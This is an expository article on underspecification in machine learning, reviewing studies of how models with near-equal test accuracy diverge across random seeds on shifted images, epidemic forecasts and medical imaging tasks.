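# Underspecification: why equally accurate neural networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs

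## What does it mean for training to leave a model underspecified?

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave 100 copies of one language model their final training on the same data. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but on one simple kind of grammatical example the scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

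The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a forty-author paper led by researchers at Google that first circulated in 2020. In it, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) argued that underspecification is a key reason why models that pass their tests later misbehave in use.

### Training, testing and the random seed

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as the label "heron". Training starts with random weights. The training program then goes through labeled examples in shuffled order, a few at a time. At each step it computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. After many thousands of steps, the outputs fit most of the examples.

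A network could fit its training examples by memorizing them, so developers set aside some examples at random before training and score the finished network on those. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, credit much of the field's success to this practice, called held-out validation. It guarantees only that a network that does well on the held-out examples will, on average, do about as well on further examples from the same source.

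The training pipeline is the full procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the settings and the validation. Each complete execution of the pipeline is called a run and produces one model. A run depends on a random seed, a number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice, unlike the choices that developers make on purpose or by convention. This makes the seed useful in experiments, because if a behavior changes when only the seed changes, the developers' deliberate choices were not enough to determine it.

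Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and are collected in the same way, and out-of-distribution if their source differs systematically. For a network trained on eye photographs from one make of camera, more photographs from that camera are in-distribution and photographs from another make are out-of-distribution. As McCoy and colleagues point out, researchers usually build the standard test sets for language tasks in the same way as the training sets, so a high score on them is evidence only about in-distribution behavior. Out-of-distribution inputs can differ from the training data in many ways, and a model may handle one difference but fail on another.

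### Risk and the near-optimal set

The definition of underspecification needs a measure of how good a model is on a given source of data. Let P be the distribution from which the training data come, f a model, x an input, y its correct label, and ℓ the loss that f incurs when it outputs f(x) and the right answer was y. The risk of f on P is its average loss over examples drawn from P:

Risk(f, P) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

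If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would take every example the source could produce, but the held-out examples give an estimate.

D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the near-optimal set, which contains all the models a pipeline could return whose risk on P is about equally low. A pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many distinct models. This is harmless if the models compute almost the same function, as networks with quite different weights can. It becomes a problem when members of F* have similar risk on P but very different risk on another distribution Q where people mean to use them. Even if F* contains a model that does well on Q, validation on P gives no reason to expect the pipeline to return that one in particular.

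### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The idea is easiest to see in a model with two adjustable numbers instead of millions, and D'Amour and colleagues use a forecast of an epidemic for the purpose. The standard SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, or removed (recovered or dead). Let s be the susceptible share and i the infected share. Each infected person transmits the disease at a rate of β a day while everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Then

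ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D.

Near the start of an epidemic, almost everybody is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Different values of β and D can therefore produce the same early growth. A disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1 day grows at 0.1 a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. In both, infections double about once a week. If a forecaster fitted the model to the first few weeks and held back some of those days at random as a test, the model would predict the held-back days well with either pair of values.

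The later course of the two epidemics depends on a different combination, R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, give a short derivation of the peak. The quantity s + i − (ln s)/R stays constant through the whole epidemic, and since s is about 1 and i about 0 at the outset, its value is 1. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R, because from then on each case infects fewer than one other person. Putting s = 1/R into the constant gives

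peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

The one-day disease has an R of 1.1, peaks at about 0.4% of the population, and infects about 18% of people by the end. The twenty-day disease has an R of 3, peaks at about 30%, and infects about 94%.

Exact early data would distinguish the two cases, because the susceptible share starts to fall with the first infection and falls at different speeds in each. Epidemiologists call parameters structurally identifiable if noise-free data would determine them, and practically identifiable if real data would. The SIR model's parameters are structurally identifiable but, early in an epidemic, not practically identifiable. Clum and Mixon (2020) explain why in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, using an argument they describe as not rigorous. Early on, the total number of people infected so far closely follows a curve of the form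 a + b·e^(ct). Fitting the curve recovers c, which is β − 1/D. The values of a and b don't help separate β from D, because the forecaster doesn't know how many of the first cases had already recovered, and for any β and D that give the fitted c, some number of recoveries also gives the fitted a and b. Clum and Mixon expect any further information in the small departures from this curve to be "dwarfed by noise".

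Simulations confirm this and show that the problem can last well into an epidemic. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, generated 1,000 noisy records of a single epidemic with a true R of 3 in a population of ten million, and fitted the model to each. The estimates fell close to a line along which β − 1/D hardly changes, but R ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the records ran until more than half the population had caught the disease. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, simulated an epidemic whose hospital admissions peaked on day 50. Fits to the first 40 days recovered only the growth rate reliably.

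Real forecasters faced the same difficulty in England in December 2021, when early data clearly showed that the Omicron variant was outgrowing Delta but not how high the coming wave would peak. One group's preliminary projections of the peak ranged from 1,500 to 25,000 hospital admissions a day. Much of that range reflects different assumptions about lockdown measures and severity, so it is an imperfect example of the ambiguity between β and D, but it gives an idea of how much can depend on a quantity that a good fit leaves undetermined.

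A different kind of information would settle the matter. Researchers can follow individual patients, for instance in households, to find out how long they stay infectious. Ten times as many early case counts would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise.

In the terms of the last section, a pair (β, D) is a model, the early weeks are P, the later epidemic lies outside P, and F* is the curve of all pairs for which β − 1/D is 0.1. Along that curve, R equals 1 + 0.1·D. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) takes the example of an outbreak growing at 1/28 a day, for which the same arithmetic gives an R of 1.5 if the infectious period is 14 days and 2 if it is 28 days. Something other than the case counts, such as the starting values of the search, determines which point on the curve a fitting program returns.

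But F* here is only a thin curve in the plane. Every pair on it produces the same early growth and, because of the equations the forecaster chose, a single peak followed by a decline. The early data leave the height of that peak almost entirely open, from nearly nobody to nearly everybody. Nobody can write down the corresponding curve for a neural network, so researchers can only draw samples from it by training repeatedly.

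### When all the runs fail together

Many failures on unfamiliar inputs are structural rather than a result of underspecification. In a structural failure, an unintended rule scores better on the training data than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a network for diagnosing skin cancer that used the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was correlated with cancer in the training photographs. It reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have relied on information missing from the photographs, so a network that used the ink would score better on held-out photographs than one that ignored it. But when a clinic uses the network to help make the diagnosis, nobody has drawn the ink yet. Optimizing harder for test accuracy makes this kind of failure worse.

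When a model is underspecified, the intended rule and the unintended rule score about the same on held-out data. Both belong to F*, and the random seed can determine which one a developer gets.

Retraining with a new seed should therefore have different results in the two cases. If the failure is structural, every run will do about equally badly on ink-free photographs, even though the weights differ. If the pipeline is underspecified, some runs will do well and others badly. Both problems can also occur together, in which case the average score on these photographs will be well below the held-out score and individual runs will vary widely around that average.

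A wide spread between seeds shows that the pipeline has not fixed the behavior, but agreement between seeds does not show that the data have fixed it. All the runs share an architecture and an optimizer, and therefore an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. For example, a forecaster whose program always started its search near D = 1 might get a short infectious period every time, but that would not make the early case counts any more informative. So before calling a shared failure structural, researchers need to check whether a model following the intended rule would have scored worse on the held-out data.

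### Stress tests and retraining

By definition, ordinary test data cannot distinguish between the members of F*. Telling them apart requires a stress test, which is an evaluation designed to reveal a behavior that ordinary test data do not cover. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test.

A stratified test needs no new source of data. The tester splits the examples by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and scores each group separately, because a steady average can hide groups whose scores vary from run to run. A shifted test uses examples from a source that differs from the training source in a known way, such as blurred photographs or pictures from a camera the training data did not include. In a contrastive test, the tester changes one thing in a single input, such as "he" to "she" in a sentence where the right answer does not depend on it, and checks whether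 the output changes. Contrastive tests come closest to showing what rule a model follows, while a low score on a shifted test shows that something has gone wrong but often not why.

To detect underspecification, experimenters combine these tests with retraining. They train a set of models with one pipeline, changing only the seed or something equally innocuous, and confirm that the held-out scores are practically equal. Without this check, a spread in the stress test results might only mean that some runs were trained worse than others. They then run the stress tests and examine the variation in three respects.

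To indicate underspecification, the spread in accuracy between models should be clearly larger on the stress test than on the held-out data, and larger than chance would produce. A model with a true accuracy of 80%, tested on 1,000 examples, will typically score a point or so above or below that by chance, so small differences on small stress tests are weak evidence.

The experimenters also ask whether a developer could predict the variation from the scores normally available. If the runs with the best held-out accuracy were also the best under stress, the developer could keep the top scorer and mostly avoid the problem. A developer also cannot rely on one stress test to stand in for the rest. D'Amour and Heller follow a single image model across several kinds of image corruption and show that its rank on one is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

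The last check is whether the runs differ systematically. If one run consistently relies more than another on, say, the association between gender and occupation, that suggests the two have learned different rules. Getting different examples wrong with no clear pattern is weaker evidence of this.

D'Amour and Heller report substantial variation between seeds in every domain where they tried this, including medical imaging, language, kidney-injury prediction and genetics. They chose stress tests for properties that matter in real use, so the result is good evidence that the problem is common for such properties, but weaker evidence about how large the variation is on an arbitrary unfamiliar input. The method can also only reveal behaviors that somebody thought to test, and a few dozen seeds may miss parts of F* that the pipeline rarely reaches.

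### An older literature on equally good models

Statisticians knew of the problem before deep learning. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains every model in some class whose error is within a small tolerance ε of a reference model's error, a definition still used in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026). Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same individual. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured it on a well-known dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of the people. For 44% of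 the people, some model in the set would have reversed the prediction.

These are worst cases, which Marx and colleagues found by a mathematical search through all linear classifiers of near-best accuracy, whether or not ordinary training would produce them. A Rashomon set is in this respect larger than F*, which contains only models that a pipeline could return. The Rashomon set shows what the data and the choice of model class leave open, while F* shows what is still open after the whole training procedure. The two can differ a great deal, so an argument based on the size of one may not hold for the other.

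Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such models can disagree. If the reference model has error rate e, then no model in its Rashomon set can differ from it on more than 2e + ε of the examples used to measure that error. This is because at least one of two models must be wrong wherever their answers differ. For example, two models that are each right on 95% of a test set can disagree on at most 10% of it. Their test scores don't limit disagreement on inputs from other sources, so the same two models could in principle disagree on all of those.

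Some people who warn about the risks of advanced AI make the stronger claim that training leaves a model's behavior in novel situations unconstrained, so that good behavior in training and testing is hardly any evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. That claim has to fit the results of experiments on retrained models, both how widely equally accurate runs diverge on unfamiliar inputs and how much of their behavior stays the same.

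## How differently do equally accurate image classifiers treat altered images?

D'Amour and colleagues tested image recognition on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline network, changing only the random seed. They also used BiT, a larger network already pre-trained (given broad initial training) on a much bigger set of images. They fine-tuned it (trained it more briefly for a particular task) 30 separate times, always starting from the same pre-trained weights and varying only the seed and the rule for setting initial weights during fine-tuning.

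The researchers then ran two stress tests. The first used ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as pixelation or blur to the ImageNet test photographs. The researchers used the strongest of its five levels of damage. The second used ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings and shares 113 categories with ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

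| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 runs vary most in accuracy on pixelated photographs. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by about 11 points on pixelated photographs and half a point on unaltered ones. The spread is small on ObjectNet. The BiT runs vary most when contrast is altered, so which alteration causes the most variation depends on the pipeline.

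All of these spreads are small compared with the runs' shared drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50 run's accuracy by 56 points, and a run two standard deviations above the average would still classify only about one in four pixelated images correctly. The choice of pipeline also matters far more than the seed, since the average BiT run scores 36 points higher on these images than the average ResNet-50 run. The shared drop is not necessarily a structural failure, because the runs share an inductive bias as well as the data.

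On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16.0% of the ImageNet test images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, although their ObjectNet accuracies differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Part of the increase comes from the choice of categories, because on ImageNet photographs from the 113 categories shared with ObjectNet, the rates were 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT.

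They also make many of the same mistakes. Two ResNet-50 runs agree on 49.1% of ObjectNet images, but each is right on only about 25.9%, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images. Networks that erred at random would rarely choose the same wrong label, because there are so many categories.

ImageNet accuracy did not reliably identify the runs that were more robust to altered images. For every kind of damage that D'Amour and colleagues examined, the confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy on damaged images and ImageNet accuracy included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that included zero. For BiT it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so choosing the BiT run with the highest ImageNet accuracy might have helped somewhat on ObjectNet.

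### Could the spread be noise?

Some variation between runs is luck. Suppose that a share p of all runs label a certain image correctly. Across runs, the result on that image is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the errors that a run makes on different images are independent, the variance of its accuracy on n images is the sum of these variances divided by n², and so at most 1/(4n). The standard deviation between runs then cannot exceed

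0.5/√n,

which is 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points, for the 50,000 ImageNet test images.

The 2.4-point spread for pixelation is almost 11 times this bound, so the errors cannot be independent. A run that misses one pixelated image must be more likely than other runs to miss the next one too. The spreads for contrast and motion blur also exceed the bound in both groups of models. The spread for brightness is borderline, and the spread on unaltered ImageNet photographs is well below the bound.

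The ResNet-50 spread of 0.2 points on ObjectNet is also below the noise bound. ObjectNet has no more images than the ImageNet test set, and having fewer images only raises the bound. But the bound describes the worst case, in which each run has a 50% chance of classifying each image correctly. Nearly all runs get the easy images right and the hardest ones wrong, and these images add almost no noise, so a spread below the bound can still reflect real differences between runs.

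D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether accuracy varied between runs by more than luck would explain. The test uses a table with a row for each run, a column for each image, and a mark wherever a run made an error. Shuffling the marks within each column keeps every image as hard as it was but removes any tendency of some runs to be better than others. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the accuracies would vary by luck alone. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce at least as much variation as the real table.

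On ObjectNet, the p-value was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT, so some runs really were better than others. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the p-values were 0.203 and 0.474, so the differences between runs were about as large as you would expect by chance.

### Lucky seeds

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) studied the same question with far more runs. It separates a network's accuracy on a particular test set from its accuracy on the underlying distribution. Networks trained with different seeds can differ in test-set accuracy while hardly differing in accuracy on the distribution.

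Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, 10,000 of which are for testing. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than the remaining runs on the other half, so choosing the best of many random seeds would have gained a developer almost no accuracy on new images.

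In these runs, errors on different images were close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would have gotten both right, and 21.83% did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by two percentage points or more.

This gives a way to subtract the luck. If pᵢ is the share of runs that get image i right, then for a large test set

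real variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The squares of these figures differ by about 0.0012. The square root of that difference, about 0.03 points, is the real standard deviation, with the effect of independent errors removed. Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033. For 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points and the real one was 0.034.

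The near-equality depends on thorough, stable training. When Jordan stopped the CIFAR-10 runs after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. It was 2.08 points for fine-tuning the language model BERT-large, a notoriously unstable process.

Even equally good runs of the same pipeline will get different scores on a finite test. Jordan proves this for pipelines with a property called class-wise calibration, which holds approximately in practice. Under this property, if 30% of runs label a group of pictures "cat", then about 30% of those pictures are cats. For a task with two categories, luck then contributes a variance of e/(2n) to the scores, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. The formula fitted the results on 511 two-category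 versions of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

A tiny change at the start of training can change which images a network misclassifies. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left the seed unchanged. After long training, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. Fixing only the starting weights or only the order of the data is therefore unlikely to make runs agree.

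Models that are equally accurate on the underlying distribution can also label individual images differently. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing pictures. They varied three sources of randomness, the starting weights, the data order and dropout, separately and together. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 points within each group, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two nearly equally accurate models gave conflicting labels. This measure counts an image even if 99 models give it the same label and one gives it another, so two typical models disagree much less often.

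### What changes on unfamiliar photographs

Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other image collections. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, which its makers intended to match the original distribution. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains many artistic renderings, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With the spread found on ImageNet-Sketch, a group of 50 runs will usually contain two whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point. Runs that did well on one collection had little or no advantage on most others. The clearest exception was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance on the other.

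These measurements qualify the 2020 result for collections of natural photographs such as ObjectNet. On those collections, two typical runs with different seeds differ in true accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point, which few developers would care about.

Jordan's results also confirm that seeds matter more on unfamiliar inputs, and they show a larger difference than earlier work did. D'Amour and colleagues reported that ResNet-50 scores varied about twice as much on ObjectNet as on comparable ImageNet photographs. After noise is subtracted, the scores of Jordan's networks vary about five times as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. Jordan did not test pixelated images, but subtracting noise would hardly change the 2.4-point variation found on them, since noise can account for at most 0.22 points.

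Noise in the test scores could explain the weak correlations. In Jordan's ImageNet runs, only about 8% of the variance in test scores came from real differences in accuracy. Even if true ImageNet accuracy perfectly predicted performance on damaged images, the correlation between test scores and that performance would be no higher than about 0.29, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with 50 runs. So the results of D'Amour and colleagues don't establish that ordinary accuracy and robustness are unrelated. Either way, a developer can't use the test score to identify the better run, because it is too noisy.

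Pixelation separates runs much more than ObjectNet does. Jordan proves that the real variance equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen images, which suggests an explanation, although neither set of experiments tested it. Pixelation alters every photograph in the same way, so a network that handles it badly will fail on many images together. ObjectNet changes the angle in one photograph and the background in another, so a network's strengths and weaknesses may partly cancel out.

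### Proofs of robustness

Blur and pixelation are visible, but a classifier can also change its answer after a tiny alteration designed to fool it. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a program can prove that the label will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a given amount, ε.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and ten to spot frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They then tried to certify each network on 100 images. The digit networks had almost identical accuracies, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the average network was certified on 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

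The noise bound for 100 images is 5 points, so chance cannot explain the result for digits. The Mars results are less clear because the standard deviation was close to the bound, between 4.9 and 6.3 points, at five of the six values of ε. It reached 11.8 points only at the largest ε.

Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's test for luck by dividing the 100 images in half. For the digit networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so some of these networks really were more robust than others. For the Mars networks, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on ε. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's finding about accuracy extends to certified robustness, and the results for the digit networks support that doubt.

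The 28.9-point figure exaggerates how different the digit networks are. As ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of certified images falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each step of 0.001. A network that tolerates alterations only 0.001 larger than another can therefore score about 30 points higher. By this estimate, networks trained from different seeds typically differ by about a seventh in the size of alteration they tolerate. The program also had only five minutes for each proof, and a missing proof does not show that a harmful alteration exists.

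### Radar images and newer pre-trained models

The widest spread in accuracy in recent work comes from radar images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 small ResNets on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, changing only the initial weights. Two of these networks scored 95.7% and 96.1% on held-out simulated images. They scored 69.0% and 87.2% on real radar images from similar angles, and fell to 26.3% and 80.7% on real images from a much steeper angle.

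This pair is an extreme case, since the researchers picked the networks with the lowest and highest scores on a set of real images. Across all 50 networks, accuracy at the steep angle ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. That test had only 114 images, but the noise bound for a test that size is under 5 points. The range is partly due to some networks being worse overall, since accuracy on the held-out simulated images already varied from 87.7% to 97.0%. The steep-angle images also show only two kinds of target, so a network that misidentifies one of them can get a large part of the test wrong.

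Large pre-trained models vary much less. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used model pre-trained on images and their captions, with three seeds for each of several methods. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.05 to 0.09 points on ImageNet and 0.11 to 0.35 on five other collections, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Three seeds allow only a rough estimate, and noise could account for much of the difference between ImageNet and the other collections. For example, the bound on this noise is 0.5 points for ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 images.

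In both the CLIP and BiT experiments, every run began from the same pre-trained weights, so the results leave out any variation that repeating pre-training would add. Some evidence suggests that the starting point matters more than the fine-tuning seed. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the visual features inside networks fine-tuned to recognize birds. Two networks with the same pre-training and different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, while networks from two different pre-training methods had about 0.80. The comparison involved only a few networks and did not measure accuracy on altered images. It also used different pre-training methods, which is a bigger change than repeating pre-training with a new seed. Still, a small spread among fine-tuned copies of one model is weak evidence that the full pipeline, including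 pre-training, would produce equally similar models.

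## Do medical models that pass the same test behave alike in a new clinic?

Developers of medical image classifiers often take a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it on medical images, much as in the BiT and CLIP experiments. D'Amour and colleagues did this for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. They fine-tuned one pre-trained network ten times on photographs of the back of the eye, changing only the random seed. They then stress-tested the resulting models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Clinics own many makes of camera, so a screening program would often encounter unfamiliar ones.

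The ten runs scored almost the same on the ordinary test set of 3,712 images but differed more on the 287 images from the new camera. Chance alone would make the scores vary about 3.6 times as much on the smaller set. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the spread on the new camera was larger than that and got a z-score of 2.47 and a one-sided p-value of 0.007, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the extra spread. But ten runs and 287 images give only a rough estimate of its size, and results from one new camera are weak evidence of how much the runs would differ on another.

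Two of the runs also differed in calibration on the new type of camera, though their calibration curves nearly coincided on every familiar type. A model is well calibrated if, among the eyes to which it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. Calibration matters because a clinic refers patients whose predicted risk is above some cutoff, so two models could rank patients in the same order and still refer very different numbers of them.

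Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a network with four seeds on APTOS, a public collection of retinal photographs from several clinics, and tested it on 1,744 photographs from another collection, Messidor-2. They measured agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Average agreement fell from 0.882 on APTOS to 0.410 on Messidor-2, while the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.009 to 0.057.

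Of the 457 Messidor-2 images that showed disease serious enough for a referral, the worst run caught 16% and the best 35%. The standard deviation across runs was 8.2 points. Sampling noise with 457 images would produce at most 2.3 points, so it cannot account for the spread. Still, the runs were much more alike than this range suggests, since even the best missed about two thirds of the serious cases, although it had caught 93% of those in APTOS.

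Much of the failure came from scores that were too low overall. The best cutoff for a referral was a predicted probability of 0.187 on APTOS but 0.007 on Messidor-2. When Boumeshed and colleagues used labeled Messidor-2 images to choose a new cutoff, their main run caught 68% of the serious cases, but it also raised many more false alarms. The seeds may differ mainly in how far their scores drop on unfamiliar images, which would fit the separation between their calibration curves.

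This pipeline was also unusually fragile. It fed the network images with the red and blue channels swapped, and restoring the usual order at test time cut agreement on Messidor-2 from 0.455 to 0.074. Boumeshed and colleagues cite a more elaborate system that reached 0.642 on the same pair of collections, so the spread of 0.057 across seeds may not be typical of better-built graders.

### Skin types

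A clinic's mix of patients can also differ from the mix in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs, then scored each copy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest).

The permutation test from the ImageNet experiments found a larger spread than chance would explain only for skin type IV, with a p-value of 0.03. This is weak evidence, because testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. For example, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time even if the copies did not differ. The result is exploratory and is a reason to repeat the experiment with more runs and more photographs, but it hardly supports a conclusion about type IV skin in particular.

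### Tissue slides from another hospital

Tumor detection has larger test sets. Pathologists stain thin slices of lymph node to look for breast cancer that has spread, and the stains look different from one hospital to another. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets that tests models on unfamiliar places, users or groups, includes a tumor detection task called Camelyon17. Its training set contains 302,436 small patches of tissue images from three Dutch hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies validation images, and a fifth supplies 85,054 test patches. The benchmark's developers chose the fifth because its slides looked the most different.

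They trained the same network from scratch with ten seeds. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. At the fifth hospital, the standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points, while sampling noise for that many patches would account for at most 0.17 points. The runs certainly differed on these patches, but all the patches come from ten slides, and the runs might rank differently on another ten slides from the same hospital.

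The Camelyon17 runs already differed on patches from the training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Some were worse models overall, so the dataset is not a clean case of underspecification. When the developers moved one of the ten slides from the fifth hospital into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

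*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives a better comparison of equally accurate models, though it compares different architectures as well as different seeds. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. This variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten runs, which removes most of the effect of the seed, so much of it must come from the architecture. The variation may arise because patches from one slide look alike, so hundreds of thousands of patches contain much less variety than one would expect from their number.

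The rest of the WILDS benchmark does not show seeds mattering more on unfamiliar data. Its developers set aside two datasets that measure out-of-distribution performance on a small subgroup, because scores naturally vary more there. Across the remaining eight, which range from wildlife photographs to computer code, scores varied more between runs on the unfamiliar data in four, less in three and equally in one. Some of these comparisons use only three runs. The developers suggest that the variation may have stayed small because they trained on data from several sources and validated on another unfamiliar source. If so, results would depend more on the seed when models train on data from a single source, as is common in medicine.

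Comparing seeds can also understate how differently models that fit the same data can behave. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the experimenters froze a trained Camelyon17 network and retrained only the classifier on top of it. With ordinary training, changing the seed made essentially no difference to accuracy, because training kept returning the same classifier. When they instead trained a set of classifiers to differ from one another, the accuracies at the fifth hospital varied more than those of the ten complete networks.

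### Outlining tumors and polyps

Many medical models outline a structure on a scan instead of naming a disease. Researchers usually score them with the Dice coefficient, which compares the area A that the model marks with the area B that an expert marked:

Dice = 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

*Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* gives results for a model that outlines growths in the bowel, trained with five seeds. The model's Dice score is 1 if the outlined area matches the reference area exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap. Average Dice was about 0.92 on two familiar datasets, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. On two unfamiliar datasets, the averages were 0.765 and 0.744, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.020. The spread between seeds roughly tripled, but it was still small compared with the drop in average Dice, which was more than 0.15 on both unfamiliar datasets.

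The effect of the seed can depend on which part of a tumor the model outlines. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems on brain scans from African patients. For the tumor core, detectors trained with different seeds differed from each other as much as the two systems did, but for the whole tumor they differed much less than the systems did.

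The random seed mattered most when there was little data to learn from. *AdaSwitch3D* tested ways of adapting a breast-tumor model to unfamiliar hospitals using very few labeled scans. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of the Dice score was between 0.044 and 0.057 for every method, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. The new method did best among the usable ones with the first seed, but with another seed it did worse than three alternatives, including not adapting the model at all.

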